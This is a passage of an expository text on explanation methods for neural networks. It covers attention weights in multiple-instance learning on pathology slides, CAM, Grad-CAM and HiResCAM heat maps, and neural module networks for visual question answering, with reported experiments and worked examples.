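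Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this conclusion depends on the definition of explanation and that a test has to take the whole network into account. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, so an experimenter who sets them by hand may choose values that the network would never produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained entire networks to imitate the original predictions with different weights. They then transferred both sets of weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The original weights helped this network more than the substitutes did, which suggests that they contained information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks with equal weights on all words. Where such a network does as well as one with learned weights, the task does not need attention, and the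 learned weights are poor evidence for either side.

The equal-weights test is easy to apply to tissue because many studies include a network that takes a plain average of the patches. In the experiments of Ilse and colleagues, attention raised accuracy from 86.0% to 90.4% on colon images, but only from 74.1% to 74.5% on breast images. Chraki and colleagues found that on the lymph node slides, where tumours can be tiny, plain averaging reached an AUC of 62.5% and attention reached 98.7%. For the TP53 mutation, averaging reached 74.5% and attention 74.0%, so a map of the attention weights for TP53 shows a weighting that did not improve the predictions.

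Jain and Wallace's argument from alternative weights applies even more strongly to slides than to text. Any weights that produce the same pooled vector z produce the same prediction. If z has 500 entries, keeping it fixed places 500 conditions on the weights, and they must also add up to one. A slide with 10,000 patches has 10,000 weights, so they can shift in at least 9,499 independent directions without changing the output. A text of 200 words has fewer weights than conditions, so alternative weights aren't guaranteed to exist. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies to slides, because the attention layer gives similar weights to patches with similar features and could not produce most of these alternatives.

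In one respect, attention weights are easier to interpret on slides than on text. A recurrent network's state at each word already includes information from the surrounding words, so a weight on "not" may really concern the word after it. The network of Ilse and colleagues processes every patch separately, so each weight applies to one patch alone. In the removal tests, its maps were still less faithful than the alternatives. These tests are stronger evidence about slides than either side's results on text, because they concern the networks and images in question.

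### A second set of weights for opposing evidence

Chraki and colleagues tried to improve the weights during training instead of replacing them afterwards. CAR-MIL has two attention layers, which compute separate weights for the same patches. One set supports the prediction, and the other, the counterfactual set, should lead to a different one. Both pass through the same final classifier, so any difference in output comes from the weights. Training minimises

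L = L_cls + α × L_diff + λ × L_div.

The first term is the ordinary classification error of the main set. The second is small when the main set scores the correct class higher than the counterfactual set does, and this gap is larger than for any other class. The third penalises the distance between the two sets before softmax, so that a modest shift of attention has to account for the difference in scores. The constants α and λ set the balance between the terms.

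On a digit task in which a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, CAR-MIL's weights scored 84.6% for separating supporting from opposing digits, compared with 61.5% for ordinary attention. Much of this gap arises because ordinary attention weights have no sign, so Chraki and colleagues had to treat low weights as opposing evidence, although a low weight may only mean that the digit is irrelevant. For supporting digits alone, CAR-MIL scored 85.7% and ordinary attention 76.9%. On a second task, where the class depends on whether a bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither, the two methods tied at 86.8% for supporting digits.

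They also removed patches from breast cancer slides. The network's confidence fell steadily with CAR-MIL but unevenly with ordinary attention. For CAR-MIL, they ranked the patches by the difference between the two sets of weights, so the result supports using both maps together but gives little evidence about the main map alone.

Accuracy held up or improved. The AUC for TP53 rose from 74.0% to 78.1%, though it varied by about four points between runs, and accuracy averaged over seven types of breast tissue rose from 38.2% to 43.1%. These gains came from a version that measures the distance between the main and counterfactual weights by their angle. It ranked tumour patches in lymph nodes slightly worse than ordinary attention, at 91.7% against 93.2%. Another version, based on absolute differences, reached 94.8%. On the breast tissue slides, however, its two sets of weights were strongly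 anti-correlated, at −0.67, so the counterfactual set was not a small adjustment of the main one.

The counterfactual weights describe how the network would respond if it distributed its attention differently over the same tissue, not how it would respond to different tissue. *SCALE* (2026) points out that attention maps in general show where the evidence lies but not which features of the cells or glands matter. The maps also do not show how the network combines the evidence. For example, it might require both a dense tumour and nearby immune cells, or either one might be enough. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how closely a network's behaviour follows readable rules about tissue features.

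### Recommendations for pathology

Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, surveyed more than 100 studies and made recommendations for different questions a user might want to answer. They accept attention maps as a quick check of where a network focused, for example to spot that it had picked out pen marks or tissue folds. Before claiming that a region influenced the diagnosis, they say, researchers should alter the region and measure the effect on the output. They also recommend checking that maps stay stable across scanners, stains and hospitals, which few studies have done.

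Innani and colleagues recommend reporting results from at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method, and describing where the results differ. They consider explanations a strong aid to trust but not always necessary. A panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology likewise classed explainability as recommended, and accurate performance that carries over to new patients as essential.

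The result depends on how researchers alter the tissue. A region painted black looks unlike any real tissue, and the network may react to the black square itself, so the review suggests blurring the region or filling it with neighbouring texture. Multiple-instance networks accept any number of patches, so an experimenter can more simply leave some out. *ReaMIL* (2026) does this to measure how few patches are enough for a confident diagnosis, because highly weighted patches may be redundant or not sufficient on their own. Leaving patches out still changes the weights of the rest, as it did with patches A and B, so the change in score combines the loss of one patch with the greater influence of the others.

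## Grad-CAM: heat maps from a trained convolutional network

An ordinary convolutional classifier has no attention weights to display, but its feature maps preserve location. Adding them together, with each map weighted suitably for a given class, therefore produces a heat map for that class. Class activation mapping (CAM) takes these weights from the last layer of a network with a particular design. Grad-CAM computes them from gradients, so it works on almost any trained convolutional network.

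### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that end in global average pooling. After the last convolutional layer, such a network averages each feature map over all its locations, which leaves one number per map. The class score is a weighted sum of these numbers. Let A_k(i, j) be the value of feature map k at row i and column j, Z the number of locations in a map, and w_k the weight that links map k to the class "bird". Apart from a constant,

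S(bird) = sum over k of w_k × (1/Z) × (sum over i, j of A_k(i, j)).

The order of addition makes no difference, so one can also combine the maps at each location first and average over the locations afterwards:

M(i, j) = sum over k of w_k × A_k(i, j)

S(bird) = (1/Z) × (sum over i, j of M(i, j)).

The grid M is the class activation map. The score is the average of M, so each value in M shows how much its location raised or lowered the score. Software stretches the grid to the size of the photograph and colours it in. Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. For a photograph of a domed building, the "dome" map highlighted the round upper part and the "palace" map the flat lower part.

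Many networks of the time instead ended in several fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so information from different locations gets mixed. Zhou and colleagues had to remove these layers, add the pooling step and retrain the networks on 1.3 million photographs. VGGnet's classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, though adding two convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%.

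"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" tested class activation maps (CAM) by using them to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs. Each box enclosed the largest connected region where the map was above 20% of its maximum. Each method had five guesses per image, and a guess counted only if both the label and the box were right. The best CAM network failed on 43.0% of the validation images, compared with 50.6% for the pixel gradients of Simonyan and colleagues on the same type of network. With a more elaborate rule for choosing boxes, CAM failed on 37.1% of the test images. AlexNet, which was trained with marked object positions, failed on 34.2%.

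### Replacing the weights with gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found a substitute for w_k that requires no change to the network. They run the photograph through the network, store the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, and use backpropagation to compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every value in those maps. The average derivative over a map becomes its weight:

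α_k = (1/Z) × (sum over i, j of ∂S/∂A_k(i, j))

heat map(i, j) = max(0, sum over k of α_k × A_k(i, j)).

The weight α_k estimates how much, on average, a small increase in the values of map k would change the score. Taking the maximum with 0 sets negative values to 0, so only the locations that support the class remain.

In a network that ends in global average pooling, such as a ResNet, GoogLeNet or DenseNet, the derivative of the score with respect to A_k(i, j) is w_k/Z at every location, so its average is also w_k/Z. Grad-CAM and CAM therefore give the same map up to the factor 1/Z, which disappears when the software rescales the colours. The only other difference is that CAM's formula keeps negative values. VGG-16, which Selvaraju and colleagues used in most of their experiments, ends in three fully connected layers, so it would need retraining for CAM but not for Grad-CAM.

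Grad-CAM can also start from an output other than a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a captioning system made of a convolutional and a recurrent network, starting from the probability of the whole caption. For one photograph, the map highlighted the pizza and the man mentioned in the caption but not a woman nearby, whom the caption left out.

### An example with two feature maps

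Suppose the last layer has two 2-by-2 feature maps. Map 1 has a 4 at the top left and 0s elsewhere, and its weight is 0.5. Map 2 has a 2 at the bottom right and 0s elsewhere, and its weight is −1.

| Location | Map 1 × 0.5 | Map 2 × (−1) | Sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

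The heat map has a single bright spot at the top left and shows none of the evidence against the class. If this network ends in global average pooling, the four sums add up to the class score, apart from the constant. Here they add up to 0, so the evidence against the class was exactly as strong as the evidence for it.

Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the picture. In tests of locating objects, the share of images with a wrong label or box rose from 59.7% to 75.0% without this step. However, the negative values may be more useful than the positive ones to someone who wants to know why a score was low. The paper also describes a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients to highlight the evidence against a class. In the example, this variant would show only a 2 at the bottom right.

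The colours of a Grad-CAM map are relative to its own maximum, as they are on the tissue slides, so a weakly supported class can have as bright a map as a strongly supported one. In one experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat with noise too faint for people to notice, chosen so that VGG-16 labelled the picture "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about 10^−20, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They took this as a sign that the method is robust to such noise, but it also shows that a class can have a sharp, well-placed map even when the network gives it a probability close to zero.

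### When averaging misleads, and HiResCAM

Averaging the derivatives loses no information if they are the same at every location, as they are with global average pooling. In other networks they can differ. Suppose a 2×2 feature map has the value 3 at the top left and 2 at the bottom right, and the derivatives are +1 at the top left, −1 at the bottom right and 0 at the other two locations. The derivatives average to 0, so the map gets a weight of 0 and the heat map is blank, even though the top left raised the score and the bottom right lowered it.

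Averaging the derivatives can also highlight a place that had no effect on the score. Suppose a two-by-two map is 3 at the top left and 5 at the bottom right, and the derivative is 2 at the top left and 0 everywhere else. The weight is the average derivative, 0.5, so the heat map shows 1.5 at the top left and 2.5 at the bottom right. It is brightest at the bottom right, where a small change would not alter the score.

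Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed multiplying each value by its own derivative:

HiResCAM(i, j) = sum over k of ∂S/∂A_k(i, j) × A_k(i, j).

This gives 3 and −2 in the first example and 6 and 0 in the second. They proved that the result is exact when the last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. Such a network has a separate weight for each location in each map, and the derivative is that weight. The HiResCAM values therefore add up to the class score, apart from the constant, as CAM's values do for its own type of network.

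The proof covers fewer networks than the paper's title suggests. For a standard ResNet, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer already produces the same heat map as HiResCAM. For a network with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, Draelos and Carin acknowledge that neither method has a guarantee. HiResCAM clearly improves on Grad-CAM for networks with one fully connected layer and no global pooling. Draelos and Carin had to modify a ResNet and a DenseNet to end this way so that they could compare the two methods.

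They then showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps for the modified ResNet, without naming the methods, and collected five answers to each of three questions. In 18 of 20 object classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map better focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of the answers favoured Grad-CAM and 13% favoured HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's maps were also usually larger and rounder. Since HiResCAM is exact for this network, Grad-CAM was less faithful even though its maps looked more plausible. Its larger highlights covered more of the object than the network had used. In one photograph, Grad-CAM suggested that the label "potted plant" came from the plant alone, but HiResCAM showed that other parts of the scene had contributed. On chest scans, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart or the body wall for a finding that the network had based on the lungs.

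### Locating objects and covering patches

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on the same ImageNet task as CAM, using a threshold of 15% of each map's maximum to draw the boxes. The table gives the top-1 errors for VGG-16.

| Method | Wrong label | Wrong label or box |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients | 30.4% | 61.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 30.4% | 56.5% |
| CAM, after changing the network | 33.4% | 57.2% |

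Grad-CAM has a small lead over CAM because its network labels more images correctly. Among correctly labeled images, the box was wrong for about 38% with Grad-CAM and 36% with CAM. With five guesses, CAM was slightly ahead overall, with an error rate of 45.1% against 46.4%. Grad-CAM's main advantage is that it reaches about the same accuracy without altering the network.

Draelos and Carin object to using such tests as evidence of faithfulness. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a faithful map would highlight the tracks and score poorly. A method that spreads its highlight over the whole object scores better, whether or not the network used all of it. In their comparison, Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the outlines of objects slightly better than HiResCAM's.

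A more direct test is to cover one patch of the photograph at a time and record how far the class score falls. Selvaraju and colleagues did this for 2,510 photographs and compared the results with each type of heat map. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank all locations identically and about 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the earlier methods. The agreement is still weak, though some of the mismatch may come from the covered patches, which look unnatural.

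### What people could tell from the maps

The paper also reports two experiments with crowd workers. Both used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the heat map by a more detailed image from guided backpropagation, a variant of the pixel gradient. The results therefore do not apply directly to plain Grad-CAM heat maps.

The first experiment tested whether people could tell which class a picture explained. Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs containing exactly two kinds of object, such as a person and a horse, produced a picture for one of the two, and asked 43 workers which class it represented. They tested 90 combinations of image and class and collected nine answers for each picture. Workers chose correctly in 61.2% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and in 44.4% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would be right about half the time, so many of the pictures remained ambiguous even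 with Guided Grad-CAM.

The second experiment asked 54 workers to compare the reliability of two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet. VGG-16 was more accurate, scoring 79.1 on the test collection compared with 69.2 for AlexNet. The workers saw only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, so they had to judge by the explanations. They answered on a scale from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

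So people recognised the better network from its explanations, but did so almost as well without the Grad-CAM part. The experiment also compared only one pair of networks. VGG-16 may produce tidier pictures than AlexNet, and workers may have taken tidiness as a sign of reliability. A stricter test would include a pair in which the less accurate network produces the tidier pictures.

### Doctors and nurses

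The most practical demonstration concerns a classifier that had learned a stereotype. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each word. It did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set. In a later version of the paper, they explain that this test set had equal proportions of men and women in both classes.

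The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network had also labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The researchers checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy on the test set rose to 90%, and in their examples the new maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

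The heat maps raised the suspicion, and other evidence confirmed it. A highlighted face could mean that the network was using gender, age, glasses or a surgical mask. The pattern of mistakes pointed to gender, and retraining showed that the balance of men and women in the training data mattered.

In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) tested their classifier's Grad-CAM maps by removing and restoring the highlighted pixels, and by scrambling the network's weights to see whether the maps changed. They concluded that the predictions depended on the signing hand, as they should. The network's accuracy was 96.4% on the ordinary test images but only 85.2% when they excluded 6 of the 36 signers from the training data. Some of what it had learned about hands was therefore probably specific to the people it was trained on. A highlight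 on the hand cannot show this, because finger position and the look of a familiar hand occupy the same part of the image.

### The coarse grid

A Grad-CAM map has only as many values as each of the feature maps it comes from. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. ResNet-50 usually has a 7 by 7 grid, with cells 32 pixels wide. The beak and eye of a small bird can easily fall into one cell. Enlarging the map blends neighbouring cells into the smooth blobs typical of Grad-CAM, which makes the map look more precise than it is. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to help another network outline objects, that network missed some bicycles, probably because the frames were too thin for the grid.

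Each cell also contains information from outside its borders. In VGG-16, each value in the last convolutional layer depends on a patch of up to 196 by 196 pixels. The pixels near the centre usually matter most, but the evidence may lie outside the highlighted cell's own 16-by-16-pixel square. This applies to CAM and HiResCAM too. Their results are exact for locations in the last feature maps, but mapping those locations back to the photograph is an approximation.

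Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps made from these layers located objects less well. Their filters respond to edges and textures, which occur throughout an image and have little connection to any one class.

### Photographs with several sufficient regions

A single heat map also cannot easily show that either of two regions would be enough. Suppose a network can recognise a woodpecker from the head alone or the wing alone. Covering one makes little difference because the other is still visible, and the label changes only when both are covered. A heat map can highlight both regions, but it would look the same if the network needed the head and the wing together.

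In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) looked for such alternatives in the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. They divided each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and searched for sets of patches that were enough for a confident label. A set qualified if the network, a version of VGG, reached at least 90% of its original confidence with all other patches hidden, and if no smaller part of the set also met that threshold. Because trying every combination of 49 patches is impossible, they started with up to 15 patches that a heat map ranked highly, added one patch at a time to each, and kept the 15 combinations with the highest confidence after each round.

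Ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the image, were enough for about 80% of the photographs. With patches chosen by Grad-CAM's ranking instead, ten were enough for only about half. So Grad-CAM often leaves out part of a sufficient region or includes unnecessary patches.

The paper's figures conflict on how many photographs have several separate regions. It reports an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per photograph, but its breakdown lists only one region for 79% of the photographs and two for 15%, which implies an average of about 1.2. If two regions may share one patch, the breakdown lists one region for 59%, two for 16%, and three to five for 15%. On the more cautious figures, many photographs have more than one region, but most have just one. The results also depend on how the rest of the image is hidden. More photographs had small sufficient regions when the researchers blurred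 the hidden patches than when they blacked them out, perhaps because black patches create artificial edges.

Shitole and colleagues display the alternatives as a structured attention graph. The top level shows up to three sufficient regions that overlap as little as possible, each with the network's confidence. The levels below show each region with one patch removed, then two, and so on. A branch ends when the confidence falls below 40%. A viewer can see which patches a region depends on and that another region would have been enough on its own.

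The researchers tested the graphs on 60 students, divided into three groups. Each student saw ten photographs with an explanation, then two partly covered versions of each photograph, and had to predict which version the network would label with more confidence. Students with the graphs got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, compared with 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM and 5.4 for those with another heat map method. Guessing would give 5. The task favoured the graphs, which already show how confidence changes as parts of the image disappear. Even so, the Grad-CAM result is striking, because many people would expect a heat map to help them predict the effect of covering a region. The graphs took longer to read, and scores fell when the researchers removed either the graphs' lower levels or the option to highlight related parts by clicking.

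### Heat maps from a trained add-on

Other methods train a small additional network to draw the heat map. *TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2023) attaches one to a finished classifier whose weights stay fixed. The added network combines feature maps from three layers, which allows a finer grid, and produces a heat map for each class. During training, the method multiplies the photograph by the map and passes the result through the classifier again. The training loss favours maps that preserve the original label and penalises maps that are large or fragmented. T-TAME extends the design to transformers. *P-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2025) takes the feature maps from a second, smaller classifier, so it needs only the inputs and outputs of the classifier it explains. The paper compares the methods by keeping only the 15% of pixels that each map ranks highest and measuring the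 average drop in confidence. On VGG-16, the drop was 84% with Grad-CAM, 73% with T-TAME and 76% with P-TAME. On ResNet-50, all three were within about one percentage point of each other, and on a vision transformer P-TAME had the smallest drop, 63% against 73% for Grad-CAM. This measure closely resembles the training goal, which gives the added networks an advantage. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed instead and the test counted how often the label survived, Grad-CAM did better than P-TAME on all three networks. P-TAME builds its maps from features that the explained classifier never computed, so they can show which regions affect the classifier's output but not which of its internal features were responsible.

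## Networks assembled from modules that answer questions about images

Researchers developed modular networks mainly for visual question answering, in which a network receives an image and a question about it. A separate part of the network carries out each step, such as counting objects, comparing their sizes or checking which one is further left, and the result of each step is visible. A heat map can mark a cube and a sphere in a photograph, but it cannot show which of these steps the network carried out.

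### Choosing an answer from a list

Visual question answering is usually a classification task, because a small set of answers covers most questions. In the dataset of photographs and questions from *VQA* (2015), "yes" makes up 22.8% of all answers, "no" 15.4% and "2" 3.2%. According to *Learning Answer Embeddings for Visual Question Answering* (2018), most systems therefore used the 1,000 to 3,000 most frequent answers as their labels. These answers covered over 90% of the training examples, and the rest were left out of training. The network computes a score for each answer, as a bird classifier does for each species.

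Each question about an image calls for a different computation, but questions can share steps. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) point out that "Where is the dog?" shares one step with "What colour is the dog?" and another with "Where is the cat?" They proposed assembling a new network for every question from a stock of small reusable networks, called modules.

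### From a question to a chain of attention maps

Take the question "Is there a cube left of the red sphere?" With the module names from *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017), it becomes

exist(and(find[cube], relocate[left](find[red sphere]))).

All modules except the last output an attention map, a grid with one value for each location in the image. Unlike the soft attention weights on tissue slides, these values need not add up to one. Suppose the image shows a blue cube, the red sphere and a green cube, from left to right:

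| Module | Blue cube | Red sphere | Green cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| find[red sphere] | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| relocate[left] | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| find[cube] | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| and | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The find module combines the convolutional features x at each location with a list of numbers t that represents the words:

map = conv2(conv1(x) ⊙ W t),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and W and the two convolutions are learned. The relocate module also receives the previous map. It adds up the image features, weighted by that map, and uses the result to compute a new map. The "and" module has nothing to learn, since it takes the smaller of two values at each location. Finally, "exist" computes scores for "yes" and "no" from the values in the last map, including the largest and the smallest. Here the largest is 0.8, so the answer should be "yes". Without the blue cube it would be about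 0.1.

In the original version, a grammar program analysed the question, and fixed rules turned the analysis into a layout, which specifies the modules to use and their order. Andreas and colleagues trained all the modules together, using only images, questions and correct answers. The dog-finding module, for example, had no separate training in what dogs look like. They called the module names "a notational convenience" and expected each module to learn the behaviour its name describes because it is used in many different questions.

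"Neural Module Networks" introduced SHAPES, a collection of yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes. The module network answered 90.6% of them correctly, compared with 65.3% for a network without modules and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. When trained only on questions that required at most five modules, it still answered 89.7% of the questions that required six correctly.

Photographs were harder for the modules, which alone answered 42.7% of the questions in the VQA collection correctly, while a recurrent network that saw only the question reached 48.8%. Averaging the modules' answer probabilities with those of the recurrent network raised accuracy to 54.8%. The recurrent network may have learned that bears are usually brown, so a correct answer of "brown" may depend little on the attention maps, even if they highlight the bear.

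### Learning the layout

Networks can often guess the answer to a question about an image from the question alone, and Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) designed *CLEVR* to make this difficult. It contains 100,000 computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours, with about a million questions. The answers are balanced, so a network given only the question names colours no better than chance, getting about one in eight right. Each question comes with a program that computes the answer from a list of the objects, for example by selecting the red things and counting them. Researchers could convert these programs into "expert layouts" for training module networks.

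Hu and colleagues replaced the grammar program with a recurrent network that reads the question and writes the layout one module at a time. Each module is listed after the modules that supply its inputs, so the example becomes find[cube], find[red sphere], relocate[left], and, exist. Soft attention over the question determines which words each module receives. Choosing a module has no gradient, so they trained the network to write layouts by trial and error, as Mnih and colleagues did for RAM's glimpses. On CLEVR, trial and error alone gave 69.0% accuracy, imitating expert layouts gave 78.9%, and imitation followed by trial and error gave 83.7%.

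Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, made the whole modular network trainable by backpropagation. At each step, their Stack-NMN runs every module and takes a weighted average of the results. It keeps the attention maps in a stack, where the last map added is the first one out. For example, the "and" module removes the top two maps and puts their minimum back. After training, one module typically had over 98% of the weight at each step, even in models trained without expert layouts.

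| System | CLEVR accuracy with expert layouts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Original modules | 72.1% | – |
| Layouts from a recurrent network | 83.7% | 69.0% |
| Stack-NMN | 96.5% | 93.0% |
| Transparency by Design | 99.1% | – |
| MAC, a recurrent network without specialised modules | – | 98.9% |
| People | – | 92.6% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Johnson and colleagues warned from the start that a hand-written system could do well on CLEVR but fail on real photographs.

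The 2018 paper also tested whether people understood the steps. Evaluators saw the modules, the highlighted words and the attention maps, and rated their clarity from 1 to 4. Stack-NMN scored 3.47 with expert layouts and 3.33 without, while MAC scored 2.46. The evaluators then used the steps to predict whether the network's answer, which was hidden from them, was right. Half of the answers were. The predictions were correct 54.5% of the time with expert layouts, 62.5% without and 56.5% for MAC, each with a margin of about seven percentage points. They were clearly better than guessing only for Stack-NMN without expert layouts, and its lead over MAC may be due to chance.

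The steps that people found clearest were the least useful for predicting mistakes. Hu and colleagues suspect that a network trained to imitate expert layouts may produce an intuitive layout that does not match how the network solves the problem.

### Tracing a wrong answer to one module

Some modular networks became more accurate by letting modules exchange many feature maps instead of a single attention map. But people can't read these feature maps directly, so researchers used gradients to visualise the intermediate steps. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) show in *Transparency by Design* why this is unreliable. The network in their example first looks for a brown cylinder. When they replaced the final module, which identifies colour, with one that identifies size, the visualisation of that first step changed even though the step itself was the same.

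In one modular network, the modules that locate objects output only attention maps. Each value in a map lies between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so two cars can both have a value of 1. Softmax would make the values sum to 1, so each car would have one half. The first version of the network answered 98.7% of CLEVR questions correctly.

One of its mistakes was to call a cylinder a sphere. The object stood in a narrow space behind a blue object and in front of a large cyan cylinder. The attention map for this space was too coarse to separate objects this close, because the image features formed a grid of only 14 by 14. With a 28 by 28 grid from an earlier convolutional layer, the map became more precise and the answer was correct.

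The maps also showed faint highlights on the empty background. These had little effect on the answers because later modules found no objects there, so training did not remove them. Mascharka and colleagues added a small penalty on attention. They measured map quality by the share of highlighted regions whose centre fell on a correct object. This share rose from 41% to 90% with the penalty and to 98% with the finer grid. The penalty alone slightly lowered accuracy, from 98.7% to 98.5%, even though it improved the maps, while the two changes together raised accuracy to 99.1%.

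A harder test exposed a problem in the shape modules. In the training images, cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders always red, green, purple or cyan. When the test images swapped the two sets of colours, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 75.4%. The module for "cube" missed a cyan cube and partly highlighted a brown cylinder, while the module for "brown" worked correctly on both. Over many images, the network identified shapes correctly with a probability of 0.90 in familiar colours and 0.22 in unfamiliar ones. Its probability of identifying colours correctly fell only from 0.91 to 0.84. Further training on 3,000 images with the swapped colours raised accuracy on such images to 96.3%.

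A single heat map for the final answer would not have separated these causes so easily. However, the modules at the end of the chain, which identify a colour or count objects, output feature maps that no one can read directly. Training also used CLEVR's correct programs, which do not exist for ordinary photographs.

### When a "find" module does not find

Training on answers rewards the whole chain of modules, so one module can take over another's job. An example in the 2017 paper already suggested this. The question was about something to the right of a red metal object, and the find module for that object also used the word "right". That word could let the network start by searching the left half of the image, since a later module would look to the right.

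Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured how often modules do what their names suggest. Their network receives two photographs and a sentence, such as "All the dogs are black", and has to decide whether the sentence is true. The layout counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and compares the numbers:

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))).

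An object detector first proposes boxes around possible objects. A transformer supplies features for the boxes and words, and each locating module gives every box a probability. For the test, experts drew the correct boxes for each module on 536 examples. A proposed box matched an expert's box if the area they shared was more than half of the total area they covered. Precision is the share of boxes with a probability above 0.5 that matched a correct one. Recall is the share of correct boxes that the module found. The F1 score combines the two as

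F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Subramanian and colleagues supplied the correct layouts to test the modules alone. Even a perfect module could average only 0.89, because the detector did not propose a suitable box for every object.

When trained on answers alone with the most flexible counting module, the modular network was right in 71.2% of cases, close to the 71.7% of the same transformer without modules. The modular network's F1 score was only 0.11. In one example, the find module gave most boxes meaningless probabilities, yet the count was correct. The counting module also received the boxes' visual features, so it could identify the relevant boxes itself.

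They therefore tried counting modules without access to these features. Sum-count adds up the probabilities, which forces the earlier modules to select the right boxes. But it counts an object twice if two boxes overlap, and it counts twenty boxes with probabilities of 5% as one object. Graph-count has fewer than 300 learned weights and learns to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes.

In ordinary transformers, a word's representation includes information from its neighbours, so a find module given "car" from "red car" may select only red cars, leaving the filter module nothing to remove. To prevent this, Subramanian and colleagues hid the other words from each module. They also pretrained the find and filter modules on simpler questions, such as "Are there any red cars?", with labelled boxes.

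| Version | Accuracy | F1 of the modules |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, pretrained on boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph-count with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The best version's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower, but its F1 score was more than four times as high. For a sentence about llamas eating, the find module selected no llamas when all the words were available, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating and the photograph had none. It found the llamas once the other words were hidden. But an F1 of 0.47 is still far below 0.89, and the modules did much worse on rare objects, with an average score of 0.05 for safety pins compared with 0.71 for dogs.

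Subramanian and colleagues found that, for photographs, networks whose modules did their own jobs more faithfully were no better at handling new combinations of modules, and the least faithful version tended to generalise best. In a similar network for text, however, extra training for the modules raised the score on new types of question from 32.3 to 78.3.

The F1 score measures whether a module's output matches its name, which is narrower than faithfulness in general. With sum-count, the displayed probabilities determine the count exactly. If they fall on the wrong boxes, the display still shows what the network used, but the label "find[dogs]" is misleading.

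### Programs written by language models

More recent systems have a language model write an ordinary computer program for each question, building on an older approach that *CLEVR* made popular. In the older approach, as *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes it, one network lists all the objects in the image with their attributes and positions, another translates the question into a program, and the program runs on the list. A person can check both the list and the program.

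According to *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026), the first systems based on language models used Python code to combine a fixed set of vision tools, while newer ones such as PyVision write new tools for each question. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) calls such code a "human-readable reasoning trace". The 2026 paper is more critical because code can hide the coordinates of objects in variables and loops, which makes them hard to relate to the image.

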